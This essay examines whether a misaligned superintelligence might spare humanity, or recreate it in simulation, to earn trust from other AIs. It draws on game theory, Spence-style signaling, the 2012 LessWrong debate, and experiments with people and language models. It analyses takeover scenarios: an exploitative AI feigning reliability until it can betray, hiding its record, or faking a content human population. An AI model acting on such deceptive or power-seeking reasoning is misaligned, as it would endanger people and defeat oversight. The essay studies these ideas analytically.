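# Why a superintelligence might spare or simulate humanity to earn the trust of other AIs

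## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The track-record argument holds that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, might keep humans alive because other powerful AIs will judge its trustworthiness by how it treated humans. The argument applies even to a misaligned AI, one whose goals give no weight to human welfare. A more speculative addition is that an AI that had already destroyed humanity might rebuild it in computer simulations.

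Both ideas respond to an older worry, best known in the words of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk: the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it has other uses for your atoms. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* repeats this wording. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky described leaving people alive as an opportunity cost to such a machine, since it could have made the matter in their bodies into paperclips.

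An AI could endanger people for reasons other than wanting their atoms. It could burn the biosphere for energy, or enclose the Sun to collect its light, which would freeze the Earth. It might also want to stop people from building a second superintelligence with different goals. An AI's indifference to people would therefore not protect them. They would have to be worth more to it alive than the matter, energy and safety it would gain from their deaths, and the track-record argument is an attempt to find a reason they might be.

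### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The superintelligence may meet other powerful AIs.
2. Cooperation with them would be worth a great deal to it.
3. They will cooperate only with an AI they trust.
4. They will rely on its conduct toward humans as evidence of whether to trust it.
5. Sparing humans costs it little.
6. So it should spare them.

The "should" in the last line is one of prudence. It means that sparing humans would serve the AI's own goals, whatever they are.

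An inequality shows how the steps depend on each other. Let m be the probability that the AI meets other AIs, d the amount by which sparing humans raises the chance that they trust it, V the value of their cooperation, and C the value of what the AI gives up to keep people alive. Sparing humans is worthwhile if m × d × V is greater than C. Suppose m is 1 percent and d is one percentage point. Then V must be more than 10,000 times C, which is not absurd for an AI with ambitions on the scale of galaxies. But if d is zero, or negative because the other AIs would trust a ruthless partner more, sparing humans isn't worthwhile however large V is, so the argument depends mostly on premise 4.

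Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attack the argument there and at premise 1. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it is hard to predict whether there will be several comparable AIs. One might dominate from the start, or several might merge or jointly build a single successor to represent them. Even if there are many, they argue, the AIs would have no reason to consider one that takes from humans a thief, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for collecting his hens' eggs. AIs could respect one another's property and ignore human property without contradiction.

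The comparison is persuasive because a trading partner mainly wants to know how the AI behaves toward parties like itself. It is less persuasive when the judge expects to be the weaker party. An AI that the superintelligence could crush is in a position more like the hen's than the onlooker's, so it has some reason to ask how the superintelligence treated the last beings it could crush.

Yudkowsky and Soares also raise an objection that does not depend on the status of humans. AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are honest, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that both trust. If any of these methods works well, a track record adds little. But an AI that opens itself to inspection also exposes its weaknesses, and a more capable AI might fake what it reveals. Past conduct might therefore still be useful as evidence, because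 neither side has to expose itself to provide it.

An AI that accepted the six steps would still give human welfare no weight. It would keep humans alive much as a shopkeeper without a conscience gives a child the right change because other customers are watching. The AI would have this reason only while some observer's opinion was useful to it. The reason also covers only what that observer is likely to check, so keeping a small population in poor conditions might be enough. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. This may also be true of the problem of earning other AIs' trust.

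### Why a reputation is worth having

The premises about cooperation and trust draw on game theory, where the prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why cooperation is difficult. Historians usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment using such a game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Suppose two AIs, A and B, agree to stay out of each other's territory. Each can keep the agreement (cooperate) or secretly break it (defect). The table shows A's gain first and B's second, using the payoffs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes as the common values.

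| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so two AIs that each reason correctly about a single encounter will both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

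Cooperation can be the better choice when the game is repeated. Let p, which game theorists call the "shadow of the future", be the probability, after each round, that the two will play another. Suppose B cooperates until A first defects, and then defects forever. If A always cooperates, its expected total is 3/(1 − p). If A defects at once, it gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). A gets more by cooperating whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.9, the totals are 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

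Cooperation in a repeated game can unravel if the players know which round is last. Both will defect in that round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Foreseeing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom play this way, and game theory can account for that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that two rational players can cooperate until close to the end if a player believes there is some chance that the other simply returns like for like. Many uncooperative outcomes also remain stable, so repeated play makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. An AI certain that it had dealt with its last rival would have no further use for a reputation for cooperating, and the people whose survival depended on that reputation would lose their protection.

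The repeated game also leaves out the most distinctive feature of the track-record argument, that A's victim and A's judge are different parties. Researchers study this situation as indirect reciprocity. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that indirect reciprocity doesn't require any two individuals to meet twice, as long as members of the population keep assessing one another's acts and responding to those assessments. Concern for reputation can then lead people to help even those they are unlikely to see again, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* connects with larger-scale cooperation.

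In a typical model, a donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a cost c to itself. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), every agent has a good or bad reputation, which others see with probability q, and a social norm updates the donor's reputation after each act. When q is close to one, all eight cooperative strategies in the study can remain stable if γ > c/b, where γ is the weight an agent gives to its future payoffs. Roughly, a donor who refuses to help saves c now but loses b later. If c is 1 and b is 10, γ only needs to be just above 0.1. Premises 2 and 5 together amount to the claim that a superintelligence would face a cost-to-benefit ratio at least this favorable.

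The norm for judging agents matters as much as the ratio. Under the simplest norm, image scoring, an agent earns a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing, whoever the recipient is. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) reports that such simple norms are not enough to maintain cooperation. More successful norms also consider the recipient's reputation. Under these, a donor can refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation and still keep a good one, because observers regard the refusal as justified punishment.

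In the models, a recipient belongs to the population, has a reputation of its own, and may be the donor next time. Other AIs might not grant humans this standing, in which case killing them would not change the killer's reputation. Or they might consider humans bad recipients. If people had tried to shut the superintelligence down, a later AI could view their destruction as punishment or self-defense. The models give good reason to think that AIs could value their reputations with one another. Whether their treatment of humans would affect those reputations depends on the norms of AIs that do not yet exist or that nobody has encountered.

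### Who the judges might be

Three kinds of later AI could judge how the superintelligence treated humanity: rivals on Earth, its own successors, and AIs of alien origin. So could anyone running a simulation that contains it. These judges differ in what they could find out and how they could respond. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* stresses that reputation works only as well as the information behind it.

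Rival AIs on Earth most closely resemble the partners in the repeated game. Another company or government might build one, or surviving humans might. Such a rival would have access to physical traces, archives and perhaps witnesses, and it could refuse to deal with an AI whose past alarmed it. But a superintelligence with a long enough lead could prevent rivals from being built, which weakens the argument.

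A superintelligence that designs a more capable successor is in the position humanity was in when it built the superintelligence. If it cannot be sure of giving the successor the goals it wants, it may worry about how the successor will treat it. Sparing humans would then set a precedent for sparing one's makers. This benefit is slightly different from trust, and the successor would be free to ignore the precedent.

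AIs built by alien civilizations might be at least as powerful as the superintelligence, which would make their cooperation valuable and their hostility dangerous. They would also be badly informed about humanity. They might not meet the superintelligence for millions of years, and most of what they learned about humans would come from the AI whose honesty was in doubt. Living humans are better evidence than records, but a superintelligence might be able to fake a thriving population or keep a miserable one that looked content.

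Simulators can watch everything an AI does if its whole world runs inside their computer. They also hold all the power, so they would not need to trust the AI, and what it has at stake is reward or punishment. Nick Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that even those in base reality, the world that is not itself simulated, might have a reason to behave well, because they could not be certain they were there.

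### Three uses of simulation

An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of a civilization's past, detailed enough to contain minds like those that lived in it. Bostrom argued that at least one of three propositions is true: almost no human-level civilizations reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

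Suppose a fraction f of civilizations reach maturity, a fraction i of those are interested in running such simulations, and each interested civilization runs N of them on average. The simulated share of all people with human-type experiences is then f·i·N / (f·i·N + 1). Even if f and i are each one in a thousand, a billion simulations per interested civilization gives a share of about 99.9 percent. Since a mature civilization's computers could run enormous numbers of simulations, the share stays low only if f or i is very close to zero.

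Bostrom's conclusion leaves open which of the propositions is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) assigns a "substantial probability" to our living in a simulation but declines to give a number. He adds that such considerations may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do.

Simulation plays three roles in the debate over whether an AI would spare humanity. First, an AI that expects rivals might simulate many histories like Earth's to learn what sorts of AI civilizations tend to produce. This research gives it a use for simulated humans but little reason to keep the living ones. Second, an AI that has destroyed humanity might bring people back in simulation, hoping that later AIs will trust it more for making amends. That prospect could weaken the case for sparing anyone, because if restoring people later earns nearly as much trust, the AI can kill them now and restore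 them when someone asks. In the third role, the only one that directly favors restraint, the AI is itself inside a simulation, and someone is watching how it treats humans when it appears free to do as it likes.

Whether simulated people are conscious matters most when a simulation is meant to restore humanity. Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would have experiences, and if he is wrong, simulating humanity would restore nobody. Research on rivals, or a test of an AI, might work just as well with unconscious imitations, provided they behaved convincingly. The same simulation can also be research for the AI running it and a test of the AI inside it. If many AIs simulate Earths to study how other AIs behave, an AI in control of an Earth has some reason to suspect that it is being studied.

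## Miller's 2012 proposal: sparing humanity as a costly signal

The track-record argument appeared in nearly its present form in November 2012, in the comments on a humorous post on the forum LessWrong. *The Evil AI Overlord List* (Stuart Armstrong, 2012) gave ten tips to an AI bent on destroying humanity, such as striking quickly and never keeping resentful humans with technical skills around. The economist James Miller added two more. One was that the AI might be in a simulation whose human operators would destroy it for attacking humanity. Yudkowsky dismissed this as blackmail that a sensible AI would ignore.

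Miller also added the track-record argument. He wrote that an AI that destroyed mankind might someday meet an alien superintelligence that distrusted it partly for that reason. He called keeping people alive "a costly, and consequently credible signal that you respect intelligent life". It would show that the AI was a good partner for overcoming prisoner's dilemmas over how to divide the universe's free energy (the energy available to do work).

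A costly signal is an act that reveals a trait because those who lack the trait would not find the act worthwhile. Any AI can promise to keep an agreement, but an untrustworthy one might not be willing to give up a planet first. An AI's conduct toward humans might therefore convince an unfamiliar AI when its promises would not.

Yudkowsky called the idea "pure obvious anthropomorphic wishful thinking". The commenter nigerweiss objected that an AI might use up so many resources on humans that it could not defend itself when the aliens came. Another assumed Miller was joking. About two years later, the commenter Simulation_Brain sided with Miller, arguing that when two superhuman AIs first met, it would be quite reasonable for one to ask how the other's "originating species" was doing.

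### Hall's letter to future AIs

The idea that AIs would need to trust one another predates Miller's proposal. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall began *Beyond AI* (2007) with an open letter to future AIs. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) quotes Hall's plea that they not discard the "clunky, preliminary, primitive consciences" humans had given them, and that they study the problem a conscience is meant to solve. Turchin summarizes Hall's reason: a conscience would help AIs cooperate with one another.

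Hall explains why in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a later chapter of the book. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which "nice" strategies prospered by cooperating with each other. Hall expected AIs to do this more reliably than people, since they could keep detailed records on far more partners. An AI that did not expect to die would also have more to fear from exposure, since "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed" and it could not count on dying before it was punished.

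These reasons concern how AIs treat other AIs. To argue that AIs would also deal with humans, Hall used comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. In his example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and a slower neighbor can make one of either. If the worker trades twelve widgets for eight of the neighbor's doohickeys, the worker saves half an hour and the neighbor saves four hours, compared with each making what they received.

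The example assumes that the neighbor keeps his workshop. Half an hour is worth only four widgets to the skilled worker, but a copy of himself in the neighbor's workshop could make 64 a day. An AI can copy itself, so the gains from trade would not protect humans from an AI able to take what they have. Any protection would have to come from somewhere else, such as the opinion of other AIs.

Hall recognized that large differences in ability among AIs could remove the pressure to cooperate, but he thought it unlikely that one AI would suddenly come to dominate. In a review of Hall's book, also titled *Beyond AI*, the blogger Peter (2007) thought Hall had dismissed the danger too quickly. If AIs improve at unequal rates for long enough, he wrote, most of Hall's discussion of ethics becomes irrelevant. He compared the weaker parties to Neanderthals, who had little time to adapt as humans accumulated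 knowledge.

Miller's proposal partly answers this objection, because even an AI that had outgrown every rival on Earth might meet an alien that was its equal. Miller also treated the AI's behavior toward humans as the evidence that it could be trusted, but Hall's case for conscience does not depend on that.

### When only a reliable AI would spare humans

A signal can be costly without being credible. A lavish gift, for example, is poor evidence of honesty if swindlers give equally lavish ones. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence worked out what else a signal needs, using the example of employers who cannot tell which applicants are productive.

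In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but an amount y of it costs the more productive applicants y/2 and the others y. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement then raises an applicant's pay by 1. The less productive applicants will not meet it if y* is more than 1, and the more productive ones will if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. *Signaling Games* (2007) calls this outcome a separating equilibrium, meaning that no two types send the same signal.

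Now consider two types of misaligned superintelligence. A reliable AI keeps an agreement as long as its partner does. An exploitative AI breaks the agreement at the first opportunity. A later AI, the judge, cannot tell which type it has met, and it trusts only an AI that has spared humans. Let G be what the reliable AI gains from the judge's trust, H what the exploitative AI gains, and C what either gives up by sparing humans. The reliable AI spares humans if G is greater than C, and the exploitative AI destroys them if H is less than C. Only the reliable AI spares them if

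H < C < G.

Spence's job applicants differed in how much they gave up to send the signal. The reliable and unreliable AIs probably differ less, since either could make the same number of paperclips from Earth's matter. For the signal to distinguish them, the reliable AI must therefore gain more from being trusted.

Whether it does depends on how long the relationship is likely to last. This example uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier and assumes that the judge always defects against an AI it distrusts but cooperates with one it trusts until that AI defects. With the judge's trust, the reliable AI gets 3 instead of 1 in every round, so G is 2/(1 − p), where p is the probability of another round. The exploitative AI gets 5 instead of 1 in the first round, but gets 1 in each later round with or without trust, so H is 4 whatever p is.

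At p = 0.9, G is 20, and any cost between 4 and 20 separates the two types. In a single encounter, p is 0 and G is 2. If the cost were 3, only the exploitative AI would gain from sparing humans, so the judge would trust the wrong AI. The reliable AI gains more than the exploitative one only if p is above one half, which is also where cooperation becomes worthwhile in the repeated game.

The reliable AI in this example spares humans because it is willing to give up something now for the sake of cooperation later. Sparing them is therefore evidence of that willingness, which may be what a trading partner most needs to know about. Miller wrote instead of respect for intelligent life, which neither AI in the example has.

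An exploitative AI could pass the test if it were patient enough. It could spare humans, keep its agreements for a million years and break them once it was strong enough to win. It would gain everything from trust that a reliable AI gains, plus whatever it took by betrayal, so it would make any sacrifice that a reliable AI would make to earn that trust.

### When almost every AI would spare humans

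The track-record argument works only if sparing humans takes so few resources that an indifferent AI would do it. But the fewer resources it takes, the less it proves about the AI. Turchin estimates that a space habitat for all of humanity would need less than a hundred-billionth of the easily available matter in the solar system. C could well be below both G and H in that case, so both types would spare humans. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which every type sends the same signal.

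A bigger sacrifice might better distinguish trustworthy AIs from untrustworthy ones. Spence noted that signaling can fail when the available signals are the wrong size. If applicants can get only one unit of education or three, one is too little to distinguish the productive applicants and three are not worth getting. A superintelligence would have more options, such as keeping a few thousand people in a habitat, leaving the whole Earth alone, or giving up the Sun's energy as well. But the larger sacrifices might slow its early growth, as nigerweiss worried, and an AI indifferent to humans would make them only if it expected a correspondingly large return.

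Omitting a signal can hurt the sender even if the signal proves little. In another of Spence's equilibria, employers treat applicants with the required education as average and those without it as unproductive. If half the applicants are productive, employers pay 1.5 to those with the education and 1 to those without. Everyone therefore gets the education if it costs them less than 0.5, and employers learn nothing from it.

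Something similar could happen to an AI that destroyed humanity. Suppose the judge begins by thinking that the superintelligence is equally likely to be reliable or exploitative. It believes that a reliable AI spares humans with probability 0.99 and an exploitative one with probability 0.90. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an AI that spared humans is reliable is

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.52.

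For an AI that destroyed humans, it is

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09.

Sparing humans raises the judge's confidence only from 0.5 to 0.52, but killing them lowers it to 0.09, so the two choices differ by 43 percentage points. If the judge's willingness to cooperate rises in step with its confidence, this difference is the d in the earlier inequality, m × d × V > C. The superintelligence can therefore have a strong reason to spare humans even though doing so barely raises the judge's confidence.

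A judge might instead deal only with AIs whose chance of being reliable, by its own estimate, meets a fixed threshold. Sparing humans then affects the judge's decision only if the threshold lies between 9 and 52 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, the judge will reject the superintelligence whether or not it spares humans, and with a threshold of 5 percent, the judge will accept it either way.

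The result depends most on the assumption that exploitative AIs destroy humans more often than reliable ones do. The table keeps the starting figure at 0.5 and varies how often each type spares humans.

| Assumption | Reliable AIs that spare | Exploitative AIs that spare | Probability reliable after sparing | Probability reliable after destroying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all spare | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
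| The types differ sharply | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Nearly all destroy | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| The types behave alike | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exploitative AIs spare more often | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

If nearly all AIs destroy their makers, the judge learns little about an AI from seeing it do so. An AI that spares humans then earns a great deal of trust, and the difference is again 43 points. In the last case, the judge trusts a destroyer more because exploitative AIs take greater care to look harmless.

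There are some grounds for assuming that unreliable AIs are more likely to destroy humanity. An impatient AI is more likely both to cheat a partner and to seize nearby resources. An AI that never considers who might judge it may also be careless about its agreements. But a reliable AI may have promised humans nothing, so it could destroy them without breaking its word. Exploitative AIs that understood the penalty for destroying humans would also try to avoid it. In time, the few remaining cases of destruction might be accidents or acts of self-defense, which could be just as common among reliable AIs.

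The judge's accuracy also matters. If few AIs destroy humanity, even a small error rate can make apparent destruction much weaker evidence that an AI is unreliable. Suppose the judge always recognizes a real destroyer but mistakes 5 percent of the AIs that spared humans for destroyers. An apparent destroyer would then have about a 29 percent chance of being reliable, up from 9 percent with a judge who makes no mistakes.

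The judge would also need to learn how the two types behave. Spence's employers can correct their beliefs because they hire many people and later find out how productive they are, but a later AI may have met very few superintelligences. Even Spence's employers get no evidence about signals that nobody sends. If every AI spared its makers, no judge would discover whether a destroyer could be trusted, so an unfounded suspicion of destroyers could last indefinitely. A universe in which no AI spared its makers, and none expected credit for doing so, could be equally stable.

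### The comparison with animals

A commenter named fubarobfusco tried to show that Miller's argument proved too much. By the same reasoning, an alien superintelligence might distrust humanity because people breed animals not to fear humans and then kill and eat them. Another commenter, JoshuaZ, replied that this was a decent argument for vegetarianism.

In the signaling model, farming animals would count against humanity only if untrustworthy species did it more often than trustworthy ones. If nearly all technological species had done it, an alien would learn little from the fact that humans had too. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a farmer whose neighbors trust him whatever he takes from his hens raises the same difficulty for the track-record argument.

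The commenters also disagreed about what aliens would object to. ArisKatsaris suggested that they might hate humans for killing too few animals, since people let carnivores live and prey on herbivores. Yudkowsky replied to fubarobfusco that people treated animals so dreadfully that killing humans in revenge would signal trustworthiness, whereas Miller thought that killing them would lose an alien's trust.

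Such a norm could exist. *Parochial cooperation and the emergence of signalling norms* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2021) uses signaling theory to explain why societies require wasteful and even harmful practices, including life-threatening competitions. If human groups can come to expect harmful acts as signals, alien AIs might too.

An AI that did not know its judges' norms would have to weigh the possibilities. Suppose 3 percent of its potential judges would trust it 43 points more for sparing humans, as in the example, 1 percent would trust it 43 points more for killing them, and the rest would not care. On average, sparing humans would raise trust by about 0.9 points. With the same 1 percent chance of meeting other AIs as before, V would have to be about 11,500 times C for sparing them to be worthwhile, not much more than the earlier 10,000. But this result depends on a guess about which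 norm is more common. If the two were equally common, the AI would gain nothing on average by sparing humans.

Even then, the AI would have one reason to lean toward sparing humans. It could still kill them later if it met an alien that wanted them dead, but if it had already killed them, it could not so easily satisfy an alien that wanted them alive.

### Whether the judges need human sympathies

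Yudkowsky's charge of anthropomorphism is fair if Miller's argument requires the alien AI to care about humans, or about intelligent life in general. Killing the defenseless tends to appall people because of how they evolved and were brought up, and we have no reason to assume that an alien AI would react the same way.

But a judge can learn from conduct without being appalled by it, and the calculation above doesn't assume that the judge has feelings. A loan officer might refuse a loan to someone who cheated his last landlord because she believes such people are less likely to repay, even if she doesn't feel sorry for the landlord. Similarly, a later AI with no sympathy for humans could distrust a superintelligence for destroying them if AIs that did so were less likely to keep agreements.

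The probabilities could still rest on an assumption drawn from human psychology. In people, cruelty to the weak and dishonesty toward equals may have common causes, such as a lack of empathy or poor self-control. These traits need not be linked in an AI, so expecting its treatment of humans to predict its treatment of other AIs might be an anthropomorphic mistake. Experiments can test whether people judge one another this way, but the results would not establish that the inference holds for superintelligences.

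The case for a connection is stronger if the shared trait is foresight. An AI that spares humans only to improve its prospects with later AIs has shown that it responds to distant rewards. A potential partner might find this more reassuring than kindness. Hall made the related point that a community can influence a self-interested member with rewards and punishments but would find it hard to punish a creature without self-interest.

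An AI could also demonstrate foresight by leaving some other valuable thing unused, such as a star. Its treatment of humans is different partly because other AIs will usually have had makers too, so a judge can compare them on the same question, the one Simulation_Brain imagined AIs asking. It is also harder to change after the fact. Spence distinguished signals, which an applicant can change, from fixed characteristics, which he called indices, and he pointed out that a person cannot later change their police or service record. A superintelligence could set aside a star on the day the aliens arrived, but if it had already killed its makers, it could not undo that.

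## Experiments on whether treatment of third parties earns trust

The signaling model assumes that an agent's conduct toward a weak third party predicts its conduct toward an equal, and that observers use the first to judge the second. Researchers have tested versions of both assumptions on people and on language models. The results support the assumptions well for people who help others, less well for people who punish wrongdoers, and unevenly for AI.

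### Gifts between strangers

In Wedekind and Milinski's *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (2000), students decided whether to give money to one another. There were 79 players, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘Science’: An Evolutionary Explanation of Giving* (2000). The players were anonymous, so nobody could return a favor. A donor could see only the other player's image score, a record of how generous that player had been. Over six rounds, the players who received help had higher scores on average than those who did not. Donors who rarely gave tended to save their gifts for players with high scores, so even an ungenerous observer may respond to someone else's record.

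These gifts are not quite evidence of trust, however, because the donors could expect nothing back from the players they helped and so didn't have to rely on anyone's honesty. A later AI deciding whether to divide a galaxy with a superintelligence would have to rely on the superintelligence's honesty.

Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009) found in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers* that being generous to strangers paid off only if players could punish unhelpful ones. By analogy, a superintelligence might gain little by sparing humans unless other AIs were willing to punish one that didn't.

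### Whether helpers and punishers deserve trust

In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested trust directly with 1,199 pairs of people recruited online. In the first stage, a Helper could share money with a Recipient, and an uninvolved Punisher could pay to reduce the earnings of a Helper who did not share. One member of each pair, the Signaller, played as Helper, as Punisher, or in both roles with a different group for each.

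The other member, the Chooser, then decided how much money to send the Signaller, depending on what the Signaller had done. The experimenters tripled whatever the Chooser sent, and the Signaller decided how much to give back. The Chooser came out ahead only if the Signaller returned more than a third of the tripled sum. The last two columns of the table show the differences, in percentage points, between Signallers who helped or punished and those who did not.

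| What the Signaller could do | Pairs | Share who did it | Extra money sent to them | Extra share they returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only | 397 | 41% | 16 | 8 |
| Help only | 409 | 81% | 39 | 25 |
| Both: effect of punishing | 393 | 30% | 4 | −0.3 |
| Both: effect of helping | 393 | 82% | 37 | 22 |

Helpers received far more trust and deserved it. The Recipient had no move in the game, so could not repay a kind Helper or retaliate against a selfish one. Humans at the mercy of a superintelligence would be in a similar position, so the helping results are the best evidence here for the track-record argument, at least as it applies to people.

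They also show the same lopsided pattern as the earlier calculation in which nearly every AI spares humans. Because 81 percent of Signallers helped when helping was the only option, a Helper who shared got only about 7 points more than the average Signaller, while one who refused got about 32 points less.

Choosers could learn less from punishment. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) list the underlying averages in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*: punishers returned 45 percent of the tripled money and non-punishers 37 percent. Choosers therefore got back about $1.36 for each dollar sent to a punisher and $1.11 for each dollar sent to a non-punisher. But individual returns varied a lot. If they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen punisher would have returned more than a randomly chosen non-punisher only about 60 percent of the time.

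### Destroying humanity as a punishment

Yudkowsky replied in the 2012 thread that killing humans in revenge for their treatment of animals would signal trustworthiness, which is a claim about third-party punishment. The experiment by Jordan and colleagues gives it some support, because people who could only punish earned trust by punishing. But the effect nearly vanished when they could also help. The study's explanation is that declining to help reveals more about a person than punishing does. An AI able to destroy humanity could presumably rescue the animals without killing anyone, and an observer who reasoned like the Choosers would wonder why it hadn't.

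*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* describes punishment as a more ambiguous signal than help. People invested more in both when someone was watching, but the increase was larger for helping, and observers had a stronger preference for helpers than for punishers. In *Why we don't always punish*, 82 percent of participants preferred as a partner a third party who had compensated the victim of an unfair offer. Participants were also much more willing to choose someone who had punished on another's behalf than someone who had punished as the victim. An AI that killed humans for trying to shut it down would be in the victim's position.

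An AI that destroyed humanity for the sake of the chickens would also profit from the punishment, because it would end up owning the planet. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) found that people punished by third parties who were paid to punish then contributed less to others. They attribute this to the material incentive obscuring the punisher's motives. The AI's motives would be very unclear for the same reason.

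### Reputation among language models

Studies of AI agents mostly use donor games like the one the students played. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) put 12 copies of one model in a group and gave each 10 units of a resource. In each round, a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met twice. The donor could see what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that earlier partner had given the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back. After 12 rounds the richest six agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

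Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew more generous over the generations, but only in three of five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents became less generous. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of its resources, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two, so a small initial difference may have decided the outcome.

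The agents used conduct toward third parties as evidence. One late Claude strategy based its gifts on a weighted average, with 76 percent of the weight on the recipient's last gift and the rest on the gifts of earlier partners in the chain. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the record to a single step, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and did not emerge among Gemini agents.

Newer models make poor use of reputations. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games that reward selfishness, and told each model to maximize its own points. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the models scored 7 in the unmodified games. Showing them a new partner's past conduct raised the score to 32, but also showing them how that partner's past partners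 had behaved lowered it to 23. Letting the same players meet repeatedly produced 59, and contracts with binding payments produced 80.

The models did punish defectors, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. This is a problem for the track-record argument, because an AI evaluated this way would do best with no record, and might prefer hiding what it did to humans over treating them well. The models may have handled the information badly, since shorter histories worked better than longer ones.

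Describing the partner had a clearer effect. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, with ten runs per model in each of 18 conditions. The models cooperated 61.9 percent of the time with partners described as cooperative and 41.5 percent with partners described as competitive. The partner's actual play had a much larger effect, with the models cooperating 91.2 percent of the time with a generous partner and 17.7 percent with an exploitative one. The models used reputation as a first guess but soon relied on experience instead. That first guess would matter more between superintelligences if the first betrayal could be fatal. However, the reputations in this study supposedly came from a questionnaire, not from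 how the partner had treated anyone.

Cross and colleagues came closer to the later AI's situation by rerunning the punishment experiment with agents built on GPT-4o. An agent learned whether its partner had paid to punish someone for being selfish to a third party, then decided how much money to trust that partner with. Agents sent about the same amount to punishers as to non-punishers until a prompt asked them to consider what kind of person the partner was. They then sent punishers 50 percent of their money and non-punishers 41 percent. Punishers also returned more than non-punishers, 55 percent compared with 45 percent.

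This result resembles the human one partly because the researchers wrote personalities into the agents' prompts. Without those personalities, every agent punished, so there were no differences for anyone to detect. Punishing and repaying went together because GPT-4o was playing human characters, and those traits go together in descriptions of humans. The result is therefore little evidence about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

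### What language models count as bad conduct

An AI's reputation also depends on which acts its judges condemn. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short cases in which one person helped or refused to help another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or bad reputation. Almost all the models approved of helping someone with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing to.

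Most of the models approved of helping recipients in bad standing. Earlier models tended to condemn a refusal to help them, while later ones more often excused it. If models like these regarded humans as being in bad standing, their verdict on a superintelligence's treatment of humans might depend on which model was judging. However, the cases involved withholding things like money and food, and a model that excuses that might not excuse extermination.

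Small changes to the prompt altered the verdicts. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximize cooperation, every model they tried this on moved toward condemning refusals regardless of the recipient. When they asked models to imagine everyone following the same rule of judgment, Llama 3.1 8B gave the donor a bad reputation in every case, even for helping someone good. The people's names, which suggested their gender and cultural background, also affected the verdicts of nearly all the models.

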